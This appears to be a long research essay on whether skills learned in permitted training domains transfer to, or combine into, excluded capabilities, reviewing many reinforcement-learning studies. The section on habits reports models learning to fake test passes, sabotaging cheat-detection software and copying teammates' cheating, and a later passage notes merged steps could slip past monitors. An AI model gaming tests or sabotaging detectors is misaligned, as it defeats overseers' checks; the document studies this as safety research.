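A large saving would be clear evidence that skills transfer out of the simulation, but a small one would be weaker evidence that they don't. As Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge, the second simulator doesn't fully represent reality, and a skill that is useless under one set of altered constants may still work under the real ones.

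## Do skills learned in permitted domains work in other domains?

A developer who lets an agent practise only games, or only short Python programs, hopes that the practice won't make it better at something dangerous. Whether the practice does depends heavily on what the agent could do before training, and on whether anyone can give it a task from another domain.

### Agents that start from nothing

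AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without studying human games, takes a Go position as input, encoded as 17 grids of 19 × 19 points. It outputs 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, along with an estimate of who will win. Even if the network had learned something general, nobody could use it to plan a route or write a program, because its input can represent only Go positions and its output can represent only Go moves and the likely winner.

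XLand's agents have a wider interface because every game uses the same controls and grammar of goals. Researchers can therefore test an agent on games left out of its training, and *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reports several such tests.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the held-out tasks, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for people. Earning some reward is a low bar, since a single rewarding moment is enough. But the agent could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in its training, and it kept getting better at both hiding and seeking as training went on. Its training did include games in which it had to keep another player in view while that player pursued a different goal, so leaving out hide-and-seek removed only some of the relevant practice.

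In another test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a problem that never came up in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up. This may have been luck rather than a plan, because the agent tends to throw things when it is stuck. It failed when it needed to build several ramps. It also fell into chasms and stayed there, since its training worlds contained no inescapable traps.

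The researchers then gave the agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of several hand-made tasks. It earned at least 39% of the highest conceivable score before this training and 77% after it. An agent trained from scratch for the same time earned 9%, and nothing on most of the tasks.

One of these tasks required the agent to lead another player onto a particular floor. The other player was trying to stay close, so the agent only had to walk there, but without practice it never worked this out. After the extra training it succeeded consistently. A developer who tested for this skill at the end of the original training would have found no sign of it, even though the agent could learn it with another half an hour of training.

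All these tests took place in XLand, with the same physics and controls as in training. They show that an agent can learn to do tasks its generator never produced, provided those tasks resemble ones the generator did produce. They are not evidence that the agent could do anything outside XLand, where it has no way to receive a goal.

### From Python exercises to mathematics

A pretrained language model reads and writes text, so its interface doesn't confine it to a domain. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained such models entirely on short Python exercises that the models wrote for themselves. Each exercise concerns a program, an input and the output that the program produces. There are three kinds:

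- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

A Python interpreter checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for writing exercises. The reward is higher for harder exercises, but zero for those the model always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a function that returns its input unchanged.

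A filter rejects exercises whose programs crash, give different results on two runs, or use certain modules, such as sys and shutil, that could damage the computer. Like a sandbox, the filter does little to limit what the model might learn.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Coding before | Coding after |
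|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

Maths improved more than coding in every case, although the models practised only on code. The gain was close to what direct practice achieves. Two other projects trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on maths problems that people had collected, and it scored 38.5 and 41.6. Models that other researchers trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. The subject of the training tasks alone therefore doesn't determine how far the skills transfer.

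Narrowing the exercises reduced transfer to maths. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on deduction alone, it scored 32.0 in maths instead of 38.4, while its coding score was only slightly lower, at 54.6 instead of 55.2. This would help a developer who wanted a model to learn coding without getting better at maths, but training on deduction alone still raised the maths score by 4.5 points.

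These gains look larger than they might have with other starting models. Four of the five starting models are Qwen base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0 in maths without any of these exercises, only 1.4 points below the model that Zhao and colleagues trained.

### Games and puzzles

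In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play themselves at tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. These language games are further from mathematics than Python is. The researchers then tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, which brought them to 39.7% and 46.1%. Training on three-card poker alone brought the smaller model to 43.4%, a gain equal to most of its improvement.

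To find out what had carried over, the researchers used another language model to look for patterns of reasoning in the games and the maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems call for it.

The smaller model was also tested on games it hadn't practised. In Truth and Deception, which is about misleading another player, it won 49.6% of games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 84.0% afterwards. This is the kind of transfer that a safety bound should prevent. However, the ordinary instruction-following version of the model won 75.5%, so much of the rise may come from learning to follow the rules and give valid answers.

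In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on maths and coding. Their environments show arcade games, mazes and puzzles as grids of text symbols. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 coding problems. They tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

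The model that trained on games solved 63.5% of the problems, compared with 62.3% after maths training, 59.0% after coding training and 56.0% with no extra training. The lead over maths training is small, and the model that trained on maths did better under shorter length limits. Training also taught the models to finish within the length limit. Before training, 22.6% of answers ran into it, compared with 6.5% after training on games.

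Training on logic puzzles can help a model solve much harder maths problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of logic puzzle, first on correct solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on 100 very difficult maths problems and counted how many it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

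The original model solved 16% of the problems. Training it on the puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 29%. A version of reinforcement learning that gave extra reward for correct solutions the model had previously been unlikely to write raised it to 36%.

Before puzzle training, the model almost never tried out tentative ideas or backtracked when solving maths problems. After studying the puzzle solutions, it tried out ideas about twice per maths solution and backtracked about 0.4 times. The training contained no mathematics, but it included a way of working that is useful in mathematics. A stronger model with extensive mathematical knowledge wrote the puzzle solutions, so the improvement came partly from outside the puzzles.

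### When gains stay where they were learned

Success on one outside test doesn't guarantee success on another. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on games, and its Reasoning Gym score improved. After the same training, its score went from 78.6% to 78.4% on mathematics contests, from 9.6% to 7.2% on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and from 8.0% to 8.9% on a harder version of those tasks. None of these last three changes was large enough to establish a real effect.

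Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a more systematic comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested each copy in all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained:

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
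|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training in any domain improved the model's maths, and training on logic helped almost as much as training on maths itself. But the model learned hardly any logic from training on anything except logic problems, and the same was true of puzzles. A developer could therefore have kept the model bad at these logic problems by leaving them out of training, but leaving out maths would have done very little to keep it bad at maths.

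The science test offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score about 25%, but every copy started at around 10%. The copy trained on maths finished at 19.6%, still worse than guessing. At least some of its improvement probably came from giving more answers in the required form.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the difference between domains comes from pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data probably included a lot of mathematics, some science and relatively few problems of the other two kinds. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, gives the same explanation for strong transfer in maths, code and science and weak transfer in abstract logic. If this explanation is right, transfer in computer security should be more like transfer in maths than in logic, because the internet contains a lot of writing about security.

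Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after science training alone.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in agents that act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In early experiments, the agent got better in the environment where it trained and worse in the others.

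The amount of transfer didn't match how similar the environments were. The household and laboratory tasks both involve finding and handling objects, but training on Sokoban prepared the agent for the laboratory better than training in the household did. Transfer was stronger from environments that give the agent more information to read and require more complicated plans. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. But the researchers tested part of it by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, and this consistently improved its performance in other environments. Having the agent reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills.

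A developer who wanted to keep skills from transferring to other domains could reverse this advice and use sparse environments with short tasks and no written reasoning. This would probably produce a less useful agent, and it would be hard to know whether the agent had lost its other skills. If its success rate in the online shop fell, the agent might no longer be able to shop, or it might have picked up habits from Sokoban that a little practice would remove.

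### Did the model already have the skill?

Every language model in these studies was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was trained on generated tasks. Training on those tasks may have taught the model a new skill, or it may have led the model to use a skill it already had. In the second case, the bound on environments could not have kept the model from learning the skill, because the skill came from the pretraining data.

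In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths questions but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so training seems to have strengthened the model's existing habit of writing code to reason about problems. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama.

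A rise in a Qwen model's maths score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from puzzles or games. A fairer baseline is the same model after the same training with random rewards, because the comparison would show how much of the gain depends on doing the task well.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such effects. GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one question and makes the better ones more likely. Its objective can include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength β. Let Q be the probability that the original model answers a question correctly. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the ideal result of training is a model that answers correctly with probability

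P = Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), where a = e^(1/β)

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a. If a is 100, a model that originally gets a question right 1% of the time will get it right about half the time after training, and one that gets it right once in a million attempts will get it right about once in 10,000. If Q is exactly zero, P is zero too.

This limit is less strict than it sounds. A language model gives nearly any text some tiny probability, so Q is rarely exactly zero. A developer can also train in several rounds, measuring the penalty from the latest model each time. If a is 100, three rounds would multiply the odds by a million, turning a one-in-a-million answer into one that the model gives half the time. In practice, the model also has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it, and an environment generator's easier tasks help it do so.

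The formula also applies to questions that earn a reward, but an excluded task earns none. Transfer happens because the same network answers every question, so rewarding one answer changes its answers to other questions. The formula doesn't give the size of these changes.

Ni and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on made-up tasks, such as replacing letters in a string according to a fixed rule, so that they could control exactly what the networks saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on familiar tasks improved performance on unfamiliar ones, such as applying the rule more times in a row, only when the two overlapped substantially. The improvement grew as pretraining included more examples of the unfamiliar kind, until the network had little left to learn.

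Two of the other studies had the same difficulty when the starting skill was close to zero. Meta's agents made almost no progress in the laboratory environment through reinforcement learning alone, so the researchers had to show them expert demonstrations first. Maniparambil and colleagues began with worked solutions because their model could solve hardly any of the puzzles.

Differences between model families also suggest that pretraining matters. Ni and colleagues found that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2% on a maths test but only 5.2% on a pharmacology test, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4% in maths and 16.7% in pharmacology. The same Llama model gained only 2.0 points from training on the games in *SPIRAL*, while OctoThinker, a Llama model trained on extra mathematics, gained 8.0. However, OctoThinker was a base model, so some of its larger gain may have come from learning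 how to answer questions.

Pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues also trained a model against opponents that moved at random, which is fairly close to the baseline with random rewards. Its reasoning scores collapsed. Training against a fixed opponent helped only at first. The improvement therefore depended on playing well against an opponent that kept getting better.

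Maniparambil and colleagues argue that their model gained new abilities because it solved problems that the original had failed in all 32 attempts, but 32 attempts are too few to establish that. If the original model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has only a 15% chance of solving it within 32. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 81%, and the problem looks newly solvable even though the original could occasionally solve it. The researchers themselves attribute the gain to better searching and checking with knowledge that the model already had.

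For safety, drawing out a hidden skill can matter as much as teaching a new one. A model that succeeds at an attack once in 200 attempts is much less dangerous than one that succeeds half the time, and training inside the bound could raise a model from the first rate to the second. But if the skill came from pretraining, a narrower generator may not help much, and the developer would have to remove the relevant material from the pretraining data or limit what people can do with the finished model.

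### Where did Mythos's cyber skills come from?

Anthropic's Mythos models are a commercial example of a dangerous skill developing alongside a permitted one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security holes. It attributed these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which it said also made the model better at repairing the holes.

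Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

If Anthropic's account is right, a bound that allows coding but excludes computer attacks would not have prevented this. However, the account doesn't separate the effects of practice from those of pretraining. A model that has read descriptions of thousands of past security holes may need only better general coding skills to start using that knowledge. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't rule out ordinary programming tasks that happened to involve security, and people outside the company cannot inspect the training tasks to count those that did.

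### Do habits transfer too?

Agents also learn habits in training, such as doing tasks properly or looking for ways to fake the results. These habits can carry over to other domains even when the training tasks cover a narrow subject.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where they knew such tricks could work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that earned it no reward. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

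A bound that allowed only coding would have permitted all of those training environments. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But an environment generator can easily reward cheating by accident if it writes a faulty success check.

The evidence in *Absolute Zero* is more anecdotal. A Llama model that had practised only on its own Python exercises wrote a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason for more safety research. One passage doesn't show that the model had acquired such a goal, or that the exercises caused it.

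Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and they kept cheating in new tasks. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who trains many agents together may therefore need to restrict what the agents see of each other's work, as well as which tasks they receive.

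Good habits seem to spread less easily. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier tried to correct their cheating model with ordinary safety training based on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

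These studies trained and tested for different things, so we can't conclude from them that bad habits always transfer and good ones don't. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a way to weaken the transfer of bad habits. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these environments, it cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Both models had the same tasks and rewards, so a developer who checked only which environments the generator had produced would have seen no difference between them.

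## Can permitted skills combine into excluded ones?

An agent may be able to do an excluded task by combining skills that its developer permitted. Suppose it learned in one environment to look up facts about people, in another to imitate a writing style, and in a third to send email. An office assistant needs all three skills, but together they are enough for a targeted scam. The agent could then carry out such a scam even though no environment contained one.

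### Counting the combinations

If an agent has n skills and uses d of them in a row, with repeats allowed, there are

nᵈ

possible sequences. The table shows the numbers for an agent with 25 skills, and how long a person would need to check every sequence at one per second.

| Steps | Possible sequences | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 15,625 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 390,625 | 4.5 days |
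| 6 | 244 million | 8 years |
| 8 | 153 billion | 4,800 years |

Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but anyone listing the dangerous ones has to find them among the rest. Every new skill also makes the list out of date. A 26th skill would add about 65 million six-step sequences.

A rule covers more sequences than a list. For example, banning one particular skill directly after another removes 1.9 million of the six-step sequences. But the developer has to know which pair is dangerous, and the rule does not exclude sequences with a harmless step between the two. An agent that has practised both skills separately may also combine them on its own.

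The number of skill combinations is also a problem for developers who want capable agents. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that nobody can train a model on every composite task separately, and concludes that a model should learn the basic skills and how to combine them. If this training succeeds, the agent will be able to do many composite tasks that nobody chose to train it on.

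### Combining goals with no further training

In some settings, an agent can provably do this. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can do any "and", "or" or "not" combination of tasks it has learned, with no further training, under these conditions:

- All the tasks take place in the same world, with the same actions and the same laws.
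- Every action has a predictable result.
- The tasks differ only in how much reward the agent gets in the states where an episode can end, which are called goals.

For every logical combination to be well defined, each goal's reward must also take one of two values, high if the task calls for that goal and low if it doesn't.

The agent also has to learn more than usual. An ordinary value function, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward an agent will get if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. It reflects only the best goal available from that state, usually the nearest, so it may contain no information about the others. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which estimates the total reward for taking action a and then going to a particular goal g. During training, the agent gets a very large penalty for ending at any goal other than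 g, so it learns a separate route to each one.

Simple arithmetic then combines two tasks A and B:

A and B: min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

A or B: max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

not A: Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

Here Q̄_all belongs to the task in which every goal earns the high reward, and Q̄_none to the task in which none does.

In this example, a storeroom holds eight objects, one for each combination of red or blue, square or round, and large or small. A developer trains an agent on three separate tasks: fetching something red, something square, and something large. The developer never trains it to fetch the large red square object, because that combination is excluded. The agent receives 2 for fetching a wanted object and 0 for an unwanted one, and loses 0.1 for each step. The table gives the agent's values for four of the objects.

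| Object | Steps away | "Red" | "Square" | "Large" | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Small red square | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Large red circle | 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Large blue square | 6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

To do the excluded task, the agent takes the lowest of the three values for each object and goes to the object whose lowest value is highest, which is the large red square. Each of the other four objects lacks at least two of the properties, so its lowest value is negative too. Averaging the three values, as some earlier methods did, would have sent the agent to the small red square, which is closer.

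The exclusion fails because the large red square is also something red, something square and something large. The agent learned a route to it in each of the three permitted tasks.

In general, an agent that learns K well-chosen tasks can do 2^(2^K) tasks. Learning three lets it do 256, one for every possible set of wanted objects in the storeroom, and learning five lets it do more than 4 billion.

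Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a simple video game with six kinds of object. A neural network learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and combining the learned values let it collect blue squares without further training. In a maze with four rooms, they trained an agent to reach either of the top rooms and, separately, either of the left rooms. The agent could then perform the task "neither top nor left" by going to the bottom right room, although neither training task had rewarded it for going there. It had learned a route to every goal it came across, whether or not the goal was rewarded. An agent may therefore still learn how to reach an excluded goal even if it gets no reward, or a penalty, for reaching it.

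The choice of training tasks matters very little in such predictable worlds. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that Q̄_all and Q̄_none are enough to construct the values for every other task. The agent uses Q̄_all for a task's goals and Q̄_none for all other goals. In the storeroom, the agent can do the excluded task by choosing one of eight routes it has already learned. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove large red squares from the worlds as well as from the instructions. Even that might fail with a neural network that works from pictures, since it would have seen the colour, the shape and the size separately.

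The guarantee no longer holds when actions have uncertain results. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed worlds in which every set of wanted goals calls for a different action. Eight goals make 255 such sets, so a small number of learned policies can't cover them all perfectly. But an imperfect agent can still be dangerous. In a maze with 16 goals, the combined policies came close to the best possible score as long as the agent's moves rarely went wrong.

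A later method called Skill Machines lets an agent follow instructions that specify an order, such as delivering coffee to the office before picking up the mail, again without new training.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that their method could make agents safer because people could state an agent's goal as a logical expression that others can read. This would help people see what an agent has been told to do, but anyone who can write such expressions can also write one for the excluded skill.

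### How far is the new task from the old ones?

Some combinations involve trade-offs between rewards instead of a choice of goals. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose world stays the same while its rewards change. They describe each event in the world by a list of features φ and describe a task by a list of weights w, which determine how much each feature is worth:

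reward = φ · w

For each policy π it has learned, the agent estimates the successor features ψ, which are the total amounts of each feature it expects to encounter, with later amounts counting for less. The value of an action under any weights is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

so the agent can work out how well an old policy would do on a new task without trying it. At each step, it compares all its old policies and takes the action with the highest value. If its estimates are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good on the new task as any of the old policies, and often better.

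Suppose a delivery robot tracks two features, parcels delivered and vases broken. It has learned a careful policy that delivers three parcels and breaks no vases, and a hasty one that delivers five and breaks two. Every training task penalised breakages. If someone now changes the weights to reward only broken vases, the robot can immediately break at least two, because it can use the feature it learned for avoiding damage to seek damage instead.

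Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the agent loses by relying on old policies instead of learning the best policy for the new task. If γ is the discount factor (the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before), φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates, then

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

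where the distance is measured between the new task's weights and those of the closest old task. The reasoning is short. If two tasks have similar weights, their rewards differ little at each step, so a policy that is best for one can't be far from best for the other.

For example, if γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, the estimates are exact, and rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 10. It loses at most 1 at a distance of 0.05, but the formula allows it to lose all 10 at a distance of 0.5.

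Keeping every permitted task a certain distance from the excluded ones does not ensure safety, because the formula guarantees only that an agent will do well on nearby tasks, and it may do well on distant ones too. For example, the task of breaking vases is a long way from one that rewards deliveries and penalises breakages equally (a distance of about 2.2), but the robot can still do it.

Both of these mathematical results require a world with fixed laws, which a physics bound provides. A developer who fixes the physics to confine an agent therefore makes it easier for the agent to recombine what it learns in that world.

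### Can language models learn to combine skills?

No formula describes how language models combine what they know, so researchers have to study it by experiment. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or removing characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model couldn't guess what each one did.

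The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group, and tested it on the other. The test problems required the model to apply several functions in a row without seeing their definitions.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
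| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of those right. If those errors had been its only problem, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Instead, it mostly failed when it had to apply one function after another.

Reinforcement learning on pairs changed this, although the model got a reward only for the right final answer and never saw a worked example of a pair. It also improved from 1% to 15% on chains of four, which were longer than any it had practised. The test used functions from the other group, so the model must have learned something about combining functions in general.

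The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model Countdown's basic operations, then trained it on pairs of string functions. The model solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems without having practised any combinations in Countdown. This may be the study's most worrying result for a developer who relies on a bound, because an agent could learn to combine skills in a permitted domain, then use that ability on skills it already has in an excluded one.

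Larger models show similar effects on ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model joins two problems by replacing a number in the second with a value that depends on the answer to the first. If the answer to the first problem is 7 and the second contains the number 1, the new problem calls the first answer X and replaces the 1 with Y, where Y is 6 less than X. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three:

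| Model size (parameters) | Without training on pairs | With training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The 12,000 original problems can form about 144 million ordered pairs, and Xu and colleagues used about 199,000 of them, or roughly one in 700. Training on these pairs improved the models on triples, which they never practised. Without that training, the models still solved between 40% and 70% of the triples. Practice on single problems alone can also help with pairs. After other researchers trained a smaller model on ordinary problems, it improved by 2.3 percentage points on problems of that kind and by 6.6 points on pairs.

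### Removing one combination

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) comes closest to what a developer would do with a bound, because it removed one combination and left the rest. It trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, excluding every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C (for example, 8/2 + 5) or on longer patterns that extend it, such as A/B + C + D.

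The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to use the missing patterns anyway, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. Before this training, the models could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. Training on other puzzles therefore taught them when to use the missing patterns.

In the main experiment, which left no patterns out, the models also solved larger puzzles than they had practised. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model solved 68% of those with five numbers and 41% of those with six.

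When the smallest model used a four-number expression that divided one pair by another, the expression was correct 88% of the time. This fell to 61% for expressions such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write the division before working out the complicated part. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead. The gap was smaller in the model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 91% and 80%, so this difficulty may not protect against dangerous tasks that need careful planning.

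### When practising the parts is not enough

Several studies found much less composition. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time, and tested them on problems that needed both. For example, it trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then tested them on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but mostly failed to combine them.

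These combined problems are harder than chains, where the solver can finish one part and pass the answer to the next. Here the solver has to see how an idea about whole numbers applies to polynomials. Training also gave the models no reason to combine skills, which Yuan and colleagues think may explain the result.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single-step tasks with training on composite tasks, using a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each. The tasks involve changing a data structure, such as a list. A single-step task might be to insert 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. A composite task might be to insert 4 at one position, delete the first item, insert 5 elsewhere and give the final list.

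The copy that practised single steps got better at them but gained little on sequences, and almost nothing when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions. The copy that practised sequences improved on both. The difference was largest on tasks that required combining separate lines of work at the end. Both copies did the single steps in these tasks almost perfectly, but the score of the copy that had practised only single steps soon fell to near zero as the problems grew. In a small trial with software tools, practice at making one tool call likewise didn't prepare the model well for requests that needed several.

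He and colleagues explain this with a formula. If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction ε of single-step practice tasks, then its chance of failing a task with T steps is at most

C × ε

where C measures how well the practice covers the situations that come up during the longer task. C is normally at least T. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the agent fails at most 30% of the time if the coverage is ideal. If sequences produce situations that were rare in practice, C can be so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

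Like the formula of Barreto and colleagues, this one puts an upper bound on how often an agent fails, but a developer who is relying on the agent to fail needs an upper bound on how often it succeeds.

An agent can learn the parts of a task from the whole more easily than it can combine parts it learned separately. If a mistake on the first step ruins the task, an agent that usually completes the task must usually get the first step right. So a permitted task that includes an excluded skill will probably teach that skill. For example, repairing security holes teaches an agent to find them.

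### What separates the successes from the failures?

The studies differ most clearly in whether the model practised any combinations at all. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues, models with the same starting skills did well or badly on composite tasks depending on whether they had trained on other composite tasks, and they didn't need to have practised the particular combination being tested. Park and colleagues removed one pattern from training, but their models still practised many other ways of combining the same four operations.

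Practising combinations isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that could do each part of a problem in an unusual number system. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped a great deal if earlier training had included worked examples with two parts, but not at all if it hadn't. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions from rewards alone. This may be because their model began with pairs of functions. A model that can't combine two parts will hardly ever solve a problem with three, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

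Ni and colleagues also tested whether their small networks could combine two operations. The main training data used the letter-replacing rule twice or moved the first character to the end twice, and the test used each operation once. As in their other tests, reinforcement learning helped only if pretraining had included enough similar problems.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, were more optimistic about what reinforcement learning can build. They pretrained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The network first applied single rules more reliably, then began to merge several rules into one step and reuse these merged steps in other problems. It solved problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with many more attempts. But this happened only if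 pretraining had organised the rules into procedures that the network could shorten.

The same method worked with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. After training, the model needed only 16 attempts to find short solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. Merged steps could also make an agent harder to monitor, because a monitor that looks for a known sequence of dangerous steps may not recognise a version that skips some of them.

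Based on these findings, a developer could try giving an agent only single-step tasks. This might work fairly well for an agent trained from scratch, but it would also make the agent nearly useless, since most valuable work takes many steps. Environment generators usually make tasks harder by adding steps instead, such as by having a search agent follow a chain of linked facts.

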